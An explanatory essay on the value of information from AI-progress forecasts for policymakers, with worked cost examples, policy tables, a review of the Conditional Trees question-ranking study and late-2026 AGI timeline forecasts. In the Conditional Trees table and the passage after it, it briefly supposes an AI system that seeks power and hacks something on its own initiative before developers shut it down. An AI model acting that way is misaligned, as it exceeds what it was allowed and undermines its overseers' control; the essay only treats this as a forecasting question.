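# The expected value of improving forecasts of AI progress for a policymaker

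## When a forecast is worth something: the basic calculation

Forecasts of AI progress are estimates of the AI trajectory: how fast AI capabilities will grow, which will come first, and how quickly people and firms will adopt them. Many forecasts concern a single point on that trajectory, such as when AI will be able to do most of the work that people do. A timeline is a probability distribution over the date at which AI reaches a stated level of capability like this one. Governments can use such forecasts to decide whether and when to regulate AI, and where to spend public money on its risks.

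Better forecasts cost money, and the standard measure of how much they are worth is the value of information, a concept from decision theory, the study of choice under uncertainty. The value of a piece of information is the result a decision-maker can expect when deciding with it, minus the result they can expect when deciding without it. A forecast therefore has value only through the choices it changes, and even a very accurate one is worth nothing if it changes none.

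AI policy looks like a natural place to apply the measure, because different trajectories call for different policies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the science by an international group of experts, says that by 2030 developers could reach a given level of capability with 10 to 100 times less computing power if algorithms keep improving at the upper end of current estimates. A rule that identifies dangerous models by the computing power used to build them would then miss many of them, but under slower progress it might work for years. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasts of human-level AI, advises funders to pay for research that reduces "decision-relevant uncertainty", which the calculation below defines exactly.

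### States, options and costs

Suppose a government is worried about one dangerous AI capability and must decide whether to impose rules on developers. The figures are invented and are in billions of dollars.

The world may be in one of two states, and the government doesn't control which. In the fast world, the capability arrives before the government could write rules from scratch, and in the slow world it arrives well after. The government can either impose rules now or wait. Imposing rules now causes a loss of 20 in either world, through compliance, enforcement and delayed products. Waiting causes a loss of 100 in the fast world, where the harm occurs before the country is prepared, and no loss in the slow world, where there is time to write rules later. Before any new forecast comes in, the policymaker gives the fast world a probability of 0.3, which is called the prior belief.

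To compare the options, the policymaker calculates the expected cost of each by multiplying its cost in each state by the probability of that state and adding the results. Waiting has an expected cost of 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 0 = 30. Adopting rules now costs 20 in either state, so its expected cost is 20 and it is the better choice.

Now suppose the policymaker could learn for certain, before deciding, whether the world is fast or slow. The policymaker would impose rules in the fast world, at a cost of 20, and wait in the slow world, at no cost. The fast world has a probability of 0.3, so the expected cost of deciding with this knowledge is 0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × 0 = 6. Without it, the expected cost was 20, so perfect information is worth 14.

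| | Cost in the fast world (probability 0.3) | Cost in the slow world (probability 0.7) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules now | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Wait | 100 | 0 | 30 |
| Best option in each world, with perfect information | 20 | 0 | 6 |

In symbols, let p(s) be the probability of state s and C(a, s) the cost of option a in that state. Then

Expected cost without information = minₐ Σₛ p(s) · C(a, s)

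Expected cost with perfect information = Σₛ p(s) · minₐ C(a, s)

Value of perfect information = the first line minus the second.

The two lines differ only in the order of the steps. Without information, the policymaker has to pick one option and then average over the states, whereas with perfect information, the policymaker picks the best option for each state and then averages.

A real forecast seldom settles the matter. It delivers some message m, such as "the fast world now looks twice as likely", and the policymaker revises the probabilities from p(s) to p(s | m) before choosing. The general formula allows for this:

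Value of information = minₐ Σₛ p(s) · C(a, s) − Σₘ p(m) · minₐ Σₛ p(s | m) · C(a, s)

Here p(m) is the probability, judged beforehand, that the forecast's message will be m. The forecast's value is calculated before anyone has read it because that is when somebody has to decide whether to pay for it.

The value of 14 in the example comes entirely from the slow world, which has a probability of 0.7 and in which imposing rules now would waste 20. Perfect information saves nothing in the fast world, because the policymaker was going to impose rules anyway. Decision theorists call the wasted amount the opportunity loss, which is the difference between what the chosen option costs and what the best option for that state would have cost. The value of perfect information always equals the expected opportunity loss of the best option available without it. Here that is less than the full expected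 cost of 20, because a perfect forecast cannot prevent the fast world, in which the government still has to pay for the rules.

Under the standard assumptions, information can't be worth less than zero, because the policymaker is free to ignore it. A forecast of which world the policymaker is in also can't be worth more than knowing for certain. Health economists use this upper limit to check research budgets. *Cost-Effectiveness of App-Guided Self-Management for Posttraumatic Stress*, a trial-based study of a phone app in Sweden, treats the value of perfect information as a ceiling on the cost of further research. If the research would cost more than that, the health service would do better to adopt or reject the app on the evidence it already has. The study calculates the value per user and then scales it up to 988 users a year over five years. In AI policy, the value of a forecast likewise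 grows with the size of the decision it informs.

### The decision threshold

Whether rules or waiting is better depends on p, the probability of the fast world. Waiting has an expected cost of 100p and rules now cost 20, so the two are equal when p = 20/100 = 0.2. This is the decision threshold, the probability at which the policymaker's best option changes. The policymaker should wait if p is below 0.2 and impose rules if it is above. At the prior of 0.3, the policymaker should impose rules even though the slow world is more likely, because being caught unprepared costs five times as much as the rules.

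The value of perfect information also changes with the prior. Below the threshold, the policymaker would wait without it, so perfect information saves 80 (the 100 of harm less the 20 for rules) if the world is fast and is worth 80p. Above the threshold, the policymaker would impose rules without it, so perfect information saves 20 if the world is slow and is worth 20(1 − p).

| Prior probability of the fast world | Best option without a forecast | Expected cost without a forecast | Expected cost with perfect information | Value of perfect information |
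|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Wait | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| 0.2 | Either | 20 | 4 | 16 |
| 0.3 | Rules now | 20 | 6 | 14 |
| 0.5 | Rules now | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.6 | Rules now | 20 | 12 | 8 |

The value of perfect information peaks at 16, when the prior is exactly at the threshold of 0.2. There the policymaker is fairly confident that the world is slow but has no basis for choosing between the options. At a prior of 0.5, the policymaker is as unsure as possible about the world, but perfect information is worth only 10 because the case for rules is already strong.

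*The Value of Information and Intensity of Preference* proves that this pattern holds under quite general conditions. The value of an information source, expressed in utility (a numerical measure of how good an outcome is for the decision-maker), is highest when the decision-maker is indifferent between the options and falls as the preference for one of them grows stronger. *Cost-effectiveness of a hypothetical cell or gene therapy cure* shows the same pattern in dollars. It compares a one-time cure for sickle cell disease with standard care, and the result depends on how much a health system will pay for one additional year of life in full health. At $115,000 a year, the two treatments were equally likely to be the better buy, and perfect information was worth $224,100 per patient. At $150,000, the cure came out ahead in 66 percent of the simulated runs, and the value of perfect information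 fell to $88,900. Indifference happened to coincide with fifty-fifty odds in that study, but in the AI example it occurs at a probability of 0.2, because waiting wrongly wastes 80 and regulating wrongly wastes only 20.

### Forecasts that change nothing

Suppose the prior is 0.3 and a research team offers a study that will move the policymaker to either 0.25 or 0.35, with equal chances. The study provides real evidence, but it is worth nothing to this policymaker because both numbers are above 0.2, so they would choose rules now either way. To be worth paying for, the study would need some chance of pushing the probability below 0.2. The same study could easily be valuable to a policymaker whose prior is just above 0.2, or to a government whose rules cost 30 instead of 20, which would raise the threshold to 0.3.

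The result is this stark only because the government has so few options. If it could set the strictness of its rules on a continuous scale, a small change in belief would usually call for a small change in strictness, and even a modest study would have some value. That value would be small, because a setting close to the best one is nearly as good. In smooth problems like this, the value of a study grows roughly with the square of how far it moves beliefs.

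Which way will a forecast move the policymaker? Nobody can say in advance, at least on average. The average of the probabilities that the policymaker might hold after the forecast, each weighted by the chance of ending up there, has to equal the prior:

p(fast) = Σₘ p(m) · p(fast | m)

*Conservation of Expected Evidence*, an article on the rationality forum LessWrong, says that a small chance of strong evidence in one direction must balance a large chance of weak evidence in the other. If a study has a 25 percent chance of raising the probability of the fast world from 0.3 to 0.9, it must lower that probability to an average of 0.1 in the remaining 75 percent of cases, since 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.3.

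If the world is fast, this study raises the policymaker's probability of a fast world to 0.7 on average, and if it is slow, the study lowers it to about 0.13. The policymaker doesn't know which is true, and weighting these averages by 0.3 and 0.7 gives 0.3, the probability they started with. So a policymaker who expects next year's forecasts to put advanced AI sooner than this year's should move the probability now instead of waiting for them. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* finds that several independent methods have been giving earlier dates, and recommends treating the shift as a real signal. If a policymaker expects the shift to continue, the prior should already include it.

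The study's value comes entirely from the reassuring result, because only that result changes the decision. The government already planned to impose rules at 0.3, so the alarming result, 0.9, would not change its plan. For a policymaker who starts at 0.05 and plans to wait, only an alarming result can have value. People who commission AI forecasts in the hope of spurring a government to regulate are implicitly assuming that its probability estimate is below its threshold for acting.

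### Precision and calibration

When people ask for better forecasts of AI, they often mean more precise ones, such as a date given to within three years instead of thirty. Precision, which statisticians usually call sharpness, is how concentrated a forecast's probabilities are. It differs from calibration. In *Verifying probabilistic forecasts*, Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues call a forecasting method calibrated if events happen as often as their forecast probabilities imply, so events given 30 percent should happen about 30 percent of the time. *Gneiting on calibration and sharpness* (2019), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, compares calibration to freedom from bias in ordinary estimates and sharpness to precision.

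A forecast's precision is visible in the forecast itself, but checking its calibration also requires outcomes, usually many of them. In *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007) describe the aim as "the sharper the better, subject to calibration". They also used a simulation to show why calibration isn't enough. In each of 10,000 rounds, a computer drew a random average and then an outcome scattered around it. One simulated forecaster knew the average each time and gave a narrow distribution centred on it. Another ignored the average and gave the same broad distribution every round, matching the long-run record of outcomes. Both passed a standard calibration check, which tests whether outcomes are spread evenly across the percentiles of the forecast distributions. Two other forecasters essentially passed too, even though their individual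 forecasts contained deliberate errors.

The running example shows the effect of both failings. If the government faces many decisions like this one and 30 percent of them turn out to be fast worlds, a forecaster who says 0.3 every time is perfectly calibrated. These forecasts are worth nothing, though, because the policymaker already believed 0.3. A second forecaster says 0.02 every time, which is much more precise. A policymaker who takes this at face value waits, expecting a cost of 2, but the average cost is 30, which is 10 more than with rules. The principle that information is never worth less than zero doesn't apply here, because it assumes that the user knows how far to trust the source. A policymaker who knew this forecaster's record would treat 0.02 as 0.3, choose rules, and lose nothing from the forecast.

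Agreement among forecasters calls for the same caution. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that the gap between optimistic and pessimistic projections of AI progress has narrowed. The narrower gap makes the combined forecast look more precise, but forecasters can agree on a wrong date.

### Where the method came from, and what the example leaves out

The calculation grew out of work on business decisions and statistics in the 1950s and 1960s. In a memoir of the field, Raiffa (2007) recalls coming to it from operations research, the mathematical study of military and industrial planning. Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) convinced him that classical statistics was the wrong tool for making decisions. Raiffa and Schlaifer devoted part of their 1961 book, *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, to opportunity loss and the value of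 information. Ronald Howard's 1966 paper "Information Value Theory" treated the value of information as a subject in its own right and proposed measuring what it would be worth to learn the true values of the uncertain quantities in a decision. In 1931, Janina Hosiasson had already proved a version of one underlying result, the theorem that free evidence doesn't make a decision worse in expectation.

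*On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* describes three measures of what information is worth: Schlaifer's expected gain in money, Raiffa and Schlaifer's expected gain in utility, and Howard's buying price, which is the most a decision-maker should pay for the information. For a risk-neutral policymaker, who cares only about the expected cost and not how widely costs might vary, the three are equivalent and simple subtraction is enough. For a cautious policymaker, they can conflict. The paper gives the example of two departments in one organisation that are equally risk-averse but face different gambles. Over a certain range of risk aversion, the first department's information has the higher expected gain in utility, but the second's has the higher buying price. A government that collects such estimates from several agencies could run into this problem, and the buying price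 is the safer figure to ask for because it is already in money.

The running example assumes the policymaker is risk-neutral, which is a strong assumption when one outcome is a disaster. It reduces a range of trajectories to two worlds, and assumes that the costs are known and that rules remove all of the harm and cost the same in both worlds. It offers only two options, leaving out preparation (building the capacity to impose rules quickly without imposing them yet). It also assumes that the perfect forecast is free and arrives in time, that the policymaker acts on it, and that AI developers don't change their plans because of it. Real forecasts are sometimes wrong, which lowers their value below the perfect forecast's 14.

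The prior itself may be the most doubtful simplification. The method needs a definite probability, but *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* finds that reasonable experts disagree about AI trajectories on substantive grounds, perhaps until events settle the question. Eichberger and Pasichnichenko (2025) find that when the available information does not determine the probabilities, the value of information can be negative, depending on the decision-maker's attitude to that ambiguity. A policymaker who can only place the probability of the fast world between 0.1 and 0.5 can still run the calculation at several priors. Across that range, perfect information is worth between 8 and 16, although the best choice without it is to wait at one end and to impose rules at the other.

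## Choosing the decision and the question to forecast

The government in the running example had a single decision to make and knew which forecast would help. Real governments face dozens of decisions about AI, and any one forecast bears on only a few of them. A policymaker can therefore start by listing the decisions that somebody will take in the next few years and the options for each. For each decision, the policymaker imagines two or three plausible trajectories of AI progress and writes down the best option under each. If the same option is best under all of them, no forecast of the trajectory can improve that decision. If the best option changes, the policymaker can identify which feature of the trajectory changes it and forecast that feature.

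Six common proposals fare quite differently under this test.

| Policy | Does the best version depend on the trajectory? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting duties (developers must tell the government about large training runs, test results and accidents) | Hardly | They cost little, and the government needs the information whether progress is fast or slow. |
| Compute thresholds (rules that apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power) | The number does | Faster progress in algorithms calls for a lower number or more frequent revision. |
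| Emergency powers (authority to halt a training run or withdraw a model) | Yes | Legislation takes time, so a government that waits may get the powers too late. If progress is slow, powers that sit unused for years invite misuse and worry investors. |
| Export controls on advanced chips | Yes, strongly | Controls can slow a rival for some years, but they also push it to build its own chip industry. They pay off if the dangerous capabilities arrive during the delay, and may backfire if they arrive after it. |
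| Retraining for workers | Yes, but on adoption more than on capability | The right courses depend on which jobs employers automate and how quickly. |
| Funding of safety research | The choice of projects does | If time is short, work on today's models is the better buy. With decades to spare, theory and the training of new researchers can pay off. |

A legislature can agree to regulate AI by computing power without agreeing on a timeline for AI progress, but it must agree on a timeline to choose the threshold. Similarly, a research agency that hasn't agreed on a timeline can settle the size of its safety budget more easily than the list of projects to fund.

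Reporting duties need so little forecasting because their decision threshold is low. Suppose they cost 0.5 in either world and, by giving earlier warning, reduce the harm in the fast world from 100 to 90. The threshold for a policy that helps only in the fast world is its cost divided by the harm it prevents there, here 0.5/10 = 0.05. A government worried enough to consider reporting duties probably already thinks the fast world is more than 5 percent likely. At the prior of 0.3, perfect information would save only the 0.5 spent needlessly in the slow world. The average saving is 0.35, compared with 14 for the decision about full rules.

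### Do dates matter?

People who work on AI policy disagree about how many decisions depend on timelines. In *Why AGI Timeline Research/Discourse Might Be Overrated*, Brundage (2022), who worked on policy at OpenAI at the time, argued that few do. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is roughly AI that can match people at most tasks. He accepted that the right actions would differ if AGI were one year away or a hundred, but thought they were mostly the same within a more reasonable range: assess the risks of current systems more rigorously, get developers to coordinate on safety, bring competent people into government, and start serious regulation. He also noted that he and his colleagues had correctly expected AI to get much better at producing text and images between 2020 and 2022, but that knowing this hadn't helped them prepare very much. They still had to analyse each system as it appeared,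 and some of the risks were impossible to anticipate.

Brundage was in effect claiming that, for most policies, the threshold lies outside the range of probabilities that informed people hold. This is plausible for the policies on his list, which are mostly cheap, but less so for expensive ones, as readers of his post pointed out. One argued that if powerful AGI within ten years becomes twice as likely, it is worth spending twice as much on a measure that helps only in that case. Brundage conceded that decisions to fund a favoured laboratory or buy computing power could be more sensitive to timelines than the policies he had in mind.

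Another reader, who did technical safety research, said that his choice of projects depended on how many years were left. With five years he would scale up the best existing methods, with ten he would look for new concepts, and with twenty he would spend more time building up the field. The difference between five and ten years mattered much more to him than the difference between twenty and twenty-five. A funder with similar views would pay for forecasts that distinguish between near dates, and could ignore disputes about distant ones.

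By October 2024 Brundage had changed his mind, because he had come to think that most policymakers won't act unless they see a situation as urgent. If AI is urgent, he thought, somebody has to explain credibly why. He compared this with the many warnings about pandemic preparedness before COVID.

This argument works even if the best policy is the same on every timeline. Suppose the policymaker in the running example gives the fast world a probability of 0.3 but, out of inertia, imposes rules only when that probability reaches 0.5. The policymaker then waits at an expected cost of 30, although rules would cost 20. The study described earlier has a 25 percent chance of raising the probability to 0.9 and otherwise lowers it to 0.1. To a policymaker who follows the true threshold of 0.2, the study is worth 7.5, all from the reassuring result. To the slow-moving policymaker, it is worth 17.5,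 all from the alarming result, because only that result leads them to impose rules. But an alarming forecast would have the same effect on this policymaker if it were wrong, so the gain depends on the forecast being calibrated.

The leader of PauseAI US, a group that campaigns for an indefinite pause in developing the most advanced models, argued in 2025 that people spend far too much effort on timelines. On this view, campaigners have known for at least two years that the risk of catastrophe is too high and too close, and a plan that changes with every new forecast is probably too fragile to be worth pursuing. Forecasts can also do damage when people treat the median date (the date by which AGI is as likely as not to arrive) as a deadline. Some people drop good projects that would peak in 2029 and look for faster, worse ones.

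The case for reporting duties rests on their low cost, but a pause is expensive, so the case for it has to rest on the size of the harm it would prevent. Suppose a pause costs 500 in either world. If it prevents a harm of 10,000 in the fast world, it is worthwhile when the probability of that world is above 0.05, and most new forecasts won't change the decision. If the harm is 1,000, the threshold is 0.5, and a forecast of the date could easily change it. Someone who says that enough is known about timelines is therefore relying on an estimate of the harm, which a finance ministry may not share.

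A commenter who disagreed with the PauseAI argument named several decisions that narrower timelines would change. If the current US administration will make the most important decisions about AI, advocates should focus on that administration and the people it governs. If those decisions are further off, officials may have forgotten by then what people told them in 2025, and research or training may be more useful now than publicity. Timelines also affect whether someone has time for several years of graduate school, when philanthropists should spend their money, and how closely the most powerful models will resemble today's, which determines how useful safety research on today's models is. The commenter agreed that people plan too much around a single median year and recommended planning around the whole distribution.

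The example of the administration also shows how precise a forecast needs to be. The current presidential term ends in January 2029, so an adviser deciding whom to brief needs only the probability that the important decisions will come before then. A study that moves the median forecast from 2045 to 2040 doesn't help the adviser if it leaves that probability unchanged.

### What to forecast besides a date

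Most of the dispute concerns a single date, but the six policies above depend at least as much on other features of AI progress. One is how quickly AI advances from one level of capability to the next. Suppose a government needs 18 months of lead time between deciding on a policy and its taking effect. The government can safely wait for the first clear sign of a dangerous capability if the capability will arrive three years after the sign, whatever year the sign appears, but not if it will arrive only six months after.

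A policymaker may also need to forecast the order in which capabilities will arrive. If AI learns to repair software flaws before it learns to exploit them, a government can prepare by helping hospitals and utilities adopt the repair tools. If AI learns to exploit flaws first, the government may need to restrict access to the models. For decisions about retraining and unemployment insurance, the useful forecast is how AI will spread through the economy, since employers may take years to start using AI for work it can already do.

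Two other quantities, the size of the harm and the cost of the policy, are easy to overlook because they aren't forecasts of AI progress. The running example fixed them at 100 and 20. Suppose the harm could be 40 or 160, with equal chances. The average is still 100, so without more information rules remain the best option, at a cost of 20. If the policymaker learned that the harm was 40, the expected harm from waiting would be 0.3 × 40 = 12, so waiting would be better than rules by 8. There is a 50% chance of learning this, so information about the size of the harm is worth 0.5 × 8 = 4. The next table does the same for the cost of rules, changing one quantity at a time and keeping the probability of the fast world at 0.3 in the last two rows.

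| What the policymaker learns for certain | Possible answers | Best option for each answer | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the world is fast | Fast (0.3) or slow (0.7) | Rules now; wait | 14 |
| The size of the harm | 40 or 160, equally likely | Wait; rules now | 4 |
| The cost of the rules | 5 or 35, equally likely | Rules now; wait | 2.5 |

Perfect knowledge of the trajectory is worth the most here, but nobody can provide it, and AI timelines remain very uncertain. Economists can estimate the cost of complying with a rule using fairly ordinary methods. A study of compliance costs that captures most of the 2.5 may be a better buy than a study of the trajectory that captures a small part of the 14, particularly if it is cheaper.

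### An attempt to measure which questions are worth asking

Forecasting researchers have mostly studied how to find accurate forecasters and combine their answers, and less often which questions to ask them. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) reports on a project about choosing questions, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from May 2022 to October 2023. The researchers interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, generalists with excellent prediction records, for about an hour each. They asked for the probability that by 2100 AI would cause human extinction, defined as fewer than 5,000 people surviving. They then asked which events, each at least 10 percent likely, would change that estimate the most.

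The researchers turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each, and the researchers used their judgements, along with ratings from colleagues who knew the experts' views, to choose a smaller set. Seven or eight superforecasters then rated 13 of the interview questions and 10 popular AI questions from public forecasting sites, and were asked to spend about 20 minutes on each. A separate group of 11 experts who were worried about AI each rated a few of the questions.

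For each question c, a forecaster gave the probability that the answer would be yes, P(c), and the probability of extinction U if it was, P(U|c). Together with the forecaster's overall estimate, P(U), these determine the probability of extinction if the answer is no. The researchers call their measure "value of information", but it differs from the value of information in decision theory, so "informativeness" is a clearer name:

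Informativeness = P(c) · KL(P(U|c) ‖ P(U)) + P(not c) · KL(P(U|not c) ‖ P(U))

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. When the probability of a yes-or-no event moves from p to q, it equals

KL(q ‖ p) = q · ln(q/p) + (1 − q) · ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

The formula therefore weights the change in belief that each answer would cause by the chance of that answer. To compare forecasters with different starting beliefs, McCaslin and colleagues divide the result by the entropy of U, −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p) with p = P(U), which measures how uncertain the forecaster is initially. The final score is the share of that uncertainty that the answer would remove on average. A score of 100 percent would mean the answer settles whether extinction will happen.

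Among questions due by 2030, the interview questions scored nine times as high on average as the popular ones (p = .025). Among later questions, they scored eleven times as high, but there were so few questions and forecasters that the difference could be due to chance (p = .10). The table shows the five interview questions that superforecasters found most informative, the one that experts found most informative, and the highest-scoring of the popular questions.

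| Question | Due | Superforecasters' average score | Worried experts' average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than a million people, and the world's response does little to reduce the risk | 2050 | 6.34% | Not asked |
| AI systems shut many people out of their bank accounts, voting, travel, the internet, or housing and jobs | 2030 | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years | 2030 | 1.68% | 0.64% |
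| Developers shut down an expensive AI system after it seeks power | 2050 | 1.59% | 3.00% |
| Experts judge extinction-level pathogens feasible and fairly cheap | 2030 | 1.37% | 0.18% |
| No AI system is both highly capable and, by expert judgement, aligned (reliably doing what people intend) | 2070 | 0.37% | 14.71% |
| Popular question: OpenAI announces that it has solved the alignment of superintelligent AI | 2027 | 0.28% | Not asked |

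The ranking is fragile. One superforecaster's answers gave the question about people being shut out a score of 25 percent. This person put the probability of the event at 0.5 percent and said that it would raise the probability of extinction from 0.1 to 10 percent. The other seven scores average about 0.5 percent. No difference between individual questions was statistically significant. The comparison behind the ninefold advantage is also uneven, because most of the interview questions had already been filtered for informativeness, while the researchers chose the others for their popularity. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that forecasting sites don't set out to write questions that predict extinction.

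The two groups also disagreed about which questions were most informative. The experts, who gave extinction an average probability of 17 percent, learned most from whether anyone had built an aligned system. The superforecasters, who averaged 0.25 percent, learned almost nothing from that question and more from questions about concrete harms. The samples are small, so the difference may be noise, but the theory predicts it because the value of an answer depends on what the recipient already believes. A government that copied either group's list of questions would also be adopting that group's prior.

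Little of this has been tested so far. The earliest deadline among the 23 rated questions is in June 2027, although some could resolve sooner. The question about power-seeking, for instance, would resolve as soon as a system that had cost at least $5 million hacked something on its own initiative and a developer disabled it for that reason. The superforecasters put the chance of a yes at 38 percent, and the experts put it at 54 percent. The 12 people who answered a Metaculus question about whether developers will shut down a power-seeking AI before 2050 gave a combined forecast of 70 percent.

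In a follow-up survey in early 2024, before any of the questions had fallen due, two of seven superforecasters had roughly quadrupled their estimates of extinction risk. The researchers suggest that recent events or thinking through scenarios may have caused the change. They also propose surveying the forecasters again after 2030 to see whether the answers to the questions change their beliefs as much as the forecasters had expected.

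### Changing a belief and improving a decision

The formula in *Conditional Trees* contains probabilities but no options or costs, so even a perfectly measured score can't distinguish a change of mind that alters policy from one that doesn't.

The running example shows how much the two measures can differ. U is now the event that the world is fast, with a prior of 0.3 and a threshold of 0.2. The answer to question A has a 10 percent chance of raising the probability of U to 0.93 and a 90 percent chance of lowering it to 0.23. The answer to question B is equally likely to raise it to 0.45 or lower it to 0.15. A third question is only whether the rules will cost 5 or 35, as in the earlier table.

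| Question | Probability of the fast world after the answer | Share of uncertainty removed | Value to the policymaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.93 or 0.23 | 16% | 0 |
| B | 0.45 or 0.15 | 9% | 2.5 |
| Cost of the rules | Stays at 0.3 | 0% | 2.5 |

Question A has no value for this decision because both of its answers leave the probability above 0.2, so the government imposes rules either way. It is still the better question for anyone who wants to understand AI risk, since it is almost twice as informative as question B. Question B is worth 2.5 because half the time it lowers the probability to 0.15, where waiting has an expected cost of 15, compared with 20 for imposing rules. The question about costs is worth just as much as B, although it isn't about AI progress and would score zero in a study like this.

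The score also doesn't account for timing. It measures what a forecaster would learn from the answer itself, but the answer to a question that resolves in 2050 can't help a minister who has to decide in 2027. The minister can use a forecast of that answer in 2027, but it provides only part of the information the answer would.

The interview method would still work if a government replaced extinction with one of its own decisions. McCaslin and colleagues say that the final outcome should have a strong bearing on present policy decisions. The government would ask experts what they could learn before the deadline that would make them recommend a different option, and how likely they were to learn it. It would then rank the questions by how much money each answer would save, using its own estimates of the costs. The original study was labour-intensive, and the researchers suggest holding shorter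 interviews and writing up only one or two questions from each.

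## How uncertain AI forecasts are and how much they could improve

To value a forecast, a policymaker needs to know how likely each trajectory looks now and how much new evidence could change those probabilities. The running example assumed both, but in practice they have to come from published forecasts, which disagree by decades. In late 2026, one group of forecasters expected AI to take over AI research within about a year, while the median expert on a large panel expected human-level AI around 2050.

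### Forecasts at the end of 2026

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the latest AGI forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, made in April and May 2026. The institute also ran the *Conditional Trees* study, and its panel includes more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. AGI here means a commercial system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

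These dates assume AGI arrives this century. Multiplying the experts' forecasts by 0.8, the probability that it does, gives roughly a 20 percent chance of AGI by 2039 and 40 percent by 2050. The chance doesn't reach 50 percent until the late 2050s.

The early forecast comes from the AI Futures Project, best known for *AI 2027*, its detailed 2025 scenario of very fast progress. On 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, predicted that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. By this they mean, roughly, that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much.

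Few others go this far. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz (TheZvi) put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that even people who fear an AI takeover mostly think extreme risks are a few years away, not months.

The forecasts of AI researchers as a whole fall between the panel's and the AI Futures Project's. AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences since 2016. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) describes the fourth round, published in September 2026. Respondents gave a 50 percent chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. They answered in December 2024, so their forecasts were about 21 months old when published. Only 10 percent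 of the researchers invited replied, and AI Impacts thinks the sample probably has too few people from the leading companies.

Forecasters on the website Metaculus give earlier dates than the surveyed researchers. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, their estimated time to both a "weak" and a "strong" version of AGI has shortened from about 50 years to about five, counting from 2025.

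| Forecasters | Date of forecast | Milestone and conditions | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher, if nobody slows development much | Probably 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work, on the same condition | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Metaculus users | 2025 | "Weak" and "strong" AGI by the site's criteria | About 2030 |
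| AI researchers | December 2024 | Machines better and cheaper than people at every task | Even odds by 2042 |
| AI researchers | December 2024 | Every occupation can be automated | Even odds by 2098 |
| Panel's superforecasters | April–May 2026 | AGI, if most panellists agree before 2100 that it exists | Median 2047 |
| Panel's experts | April–May 2026 | The same | Median 2050 |

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is hard to place in this table because it projects how much computing power developers will need, which is an input to AI progress. Converting that projection into a date would require another model.

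### How much of the gap comes from definitions

The survey of AI researchers shows how much a question's wording can matter. Its forecasts for when machines could do every task and when every occupation would be automated are 56 years apart, although a machine that did every task better and more cheaply than people would seem able to do every job. AI Impacts can't fully explain the gap but thinks the different definitions and framing may account for part of it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that framing can shift estimates by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same.

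A policymaker can also misread what a forecast measures. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its experts what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI had followed a "rapid" scenario. The average answer was 23 percent, which the institute initially reported as the probability of the scenario. It corrected the wording after readers of *Introducing LEAP* (2025), a forum post about the panel, pointed out the mistake. Anyone who had used 0.23 as a prior in the calculation would have relied on a probability the experts never gave.

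But definitions can't explain why the panel and the AI Futures Project disagree so much. Lifland and colleagues define AI that can automate all white-collar work as better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. This is a higher bar than the panel's 90th-percentile professional, so it should take longer to reach, yet their date is more than twenty years earlier. The panel's cost limit and its requirement that most panellists agree could make its date some years later. The panel also answered before the evidence that led the AI Futures Project to change its forecast in November. Most of the gap still looks like real disagreement about how fast AI will improve.

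Suppose the fast world in the running example means that this kind of AI arrives before 2028. The middle of the AI Futures Project's range for that probability is 0.5. The panel didn't answer this exact question, but its dates suggest a very low probability, say 0.02. The decision threshold is 0.2, so a policymaker should impose rules now under the first forecast and wait under the second. A policymaker who averages the two should impose rules if they give the AI Futures Project more than three-eighths of the weight, since 0.375 × 0.5 + 0.625 × 0.02 = 0.2. That weight should depend partly on how well each kind of forecaster has done so far.

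### The track record

In October 2026, Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI and a member of the panel, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of AI progress (Todd 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that when a leader predicted something within six months, listeners should have expected it in six to 18 months.

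| What people forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
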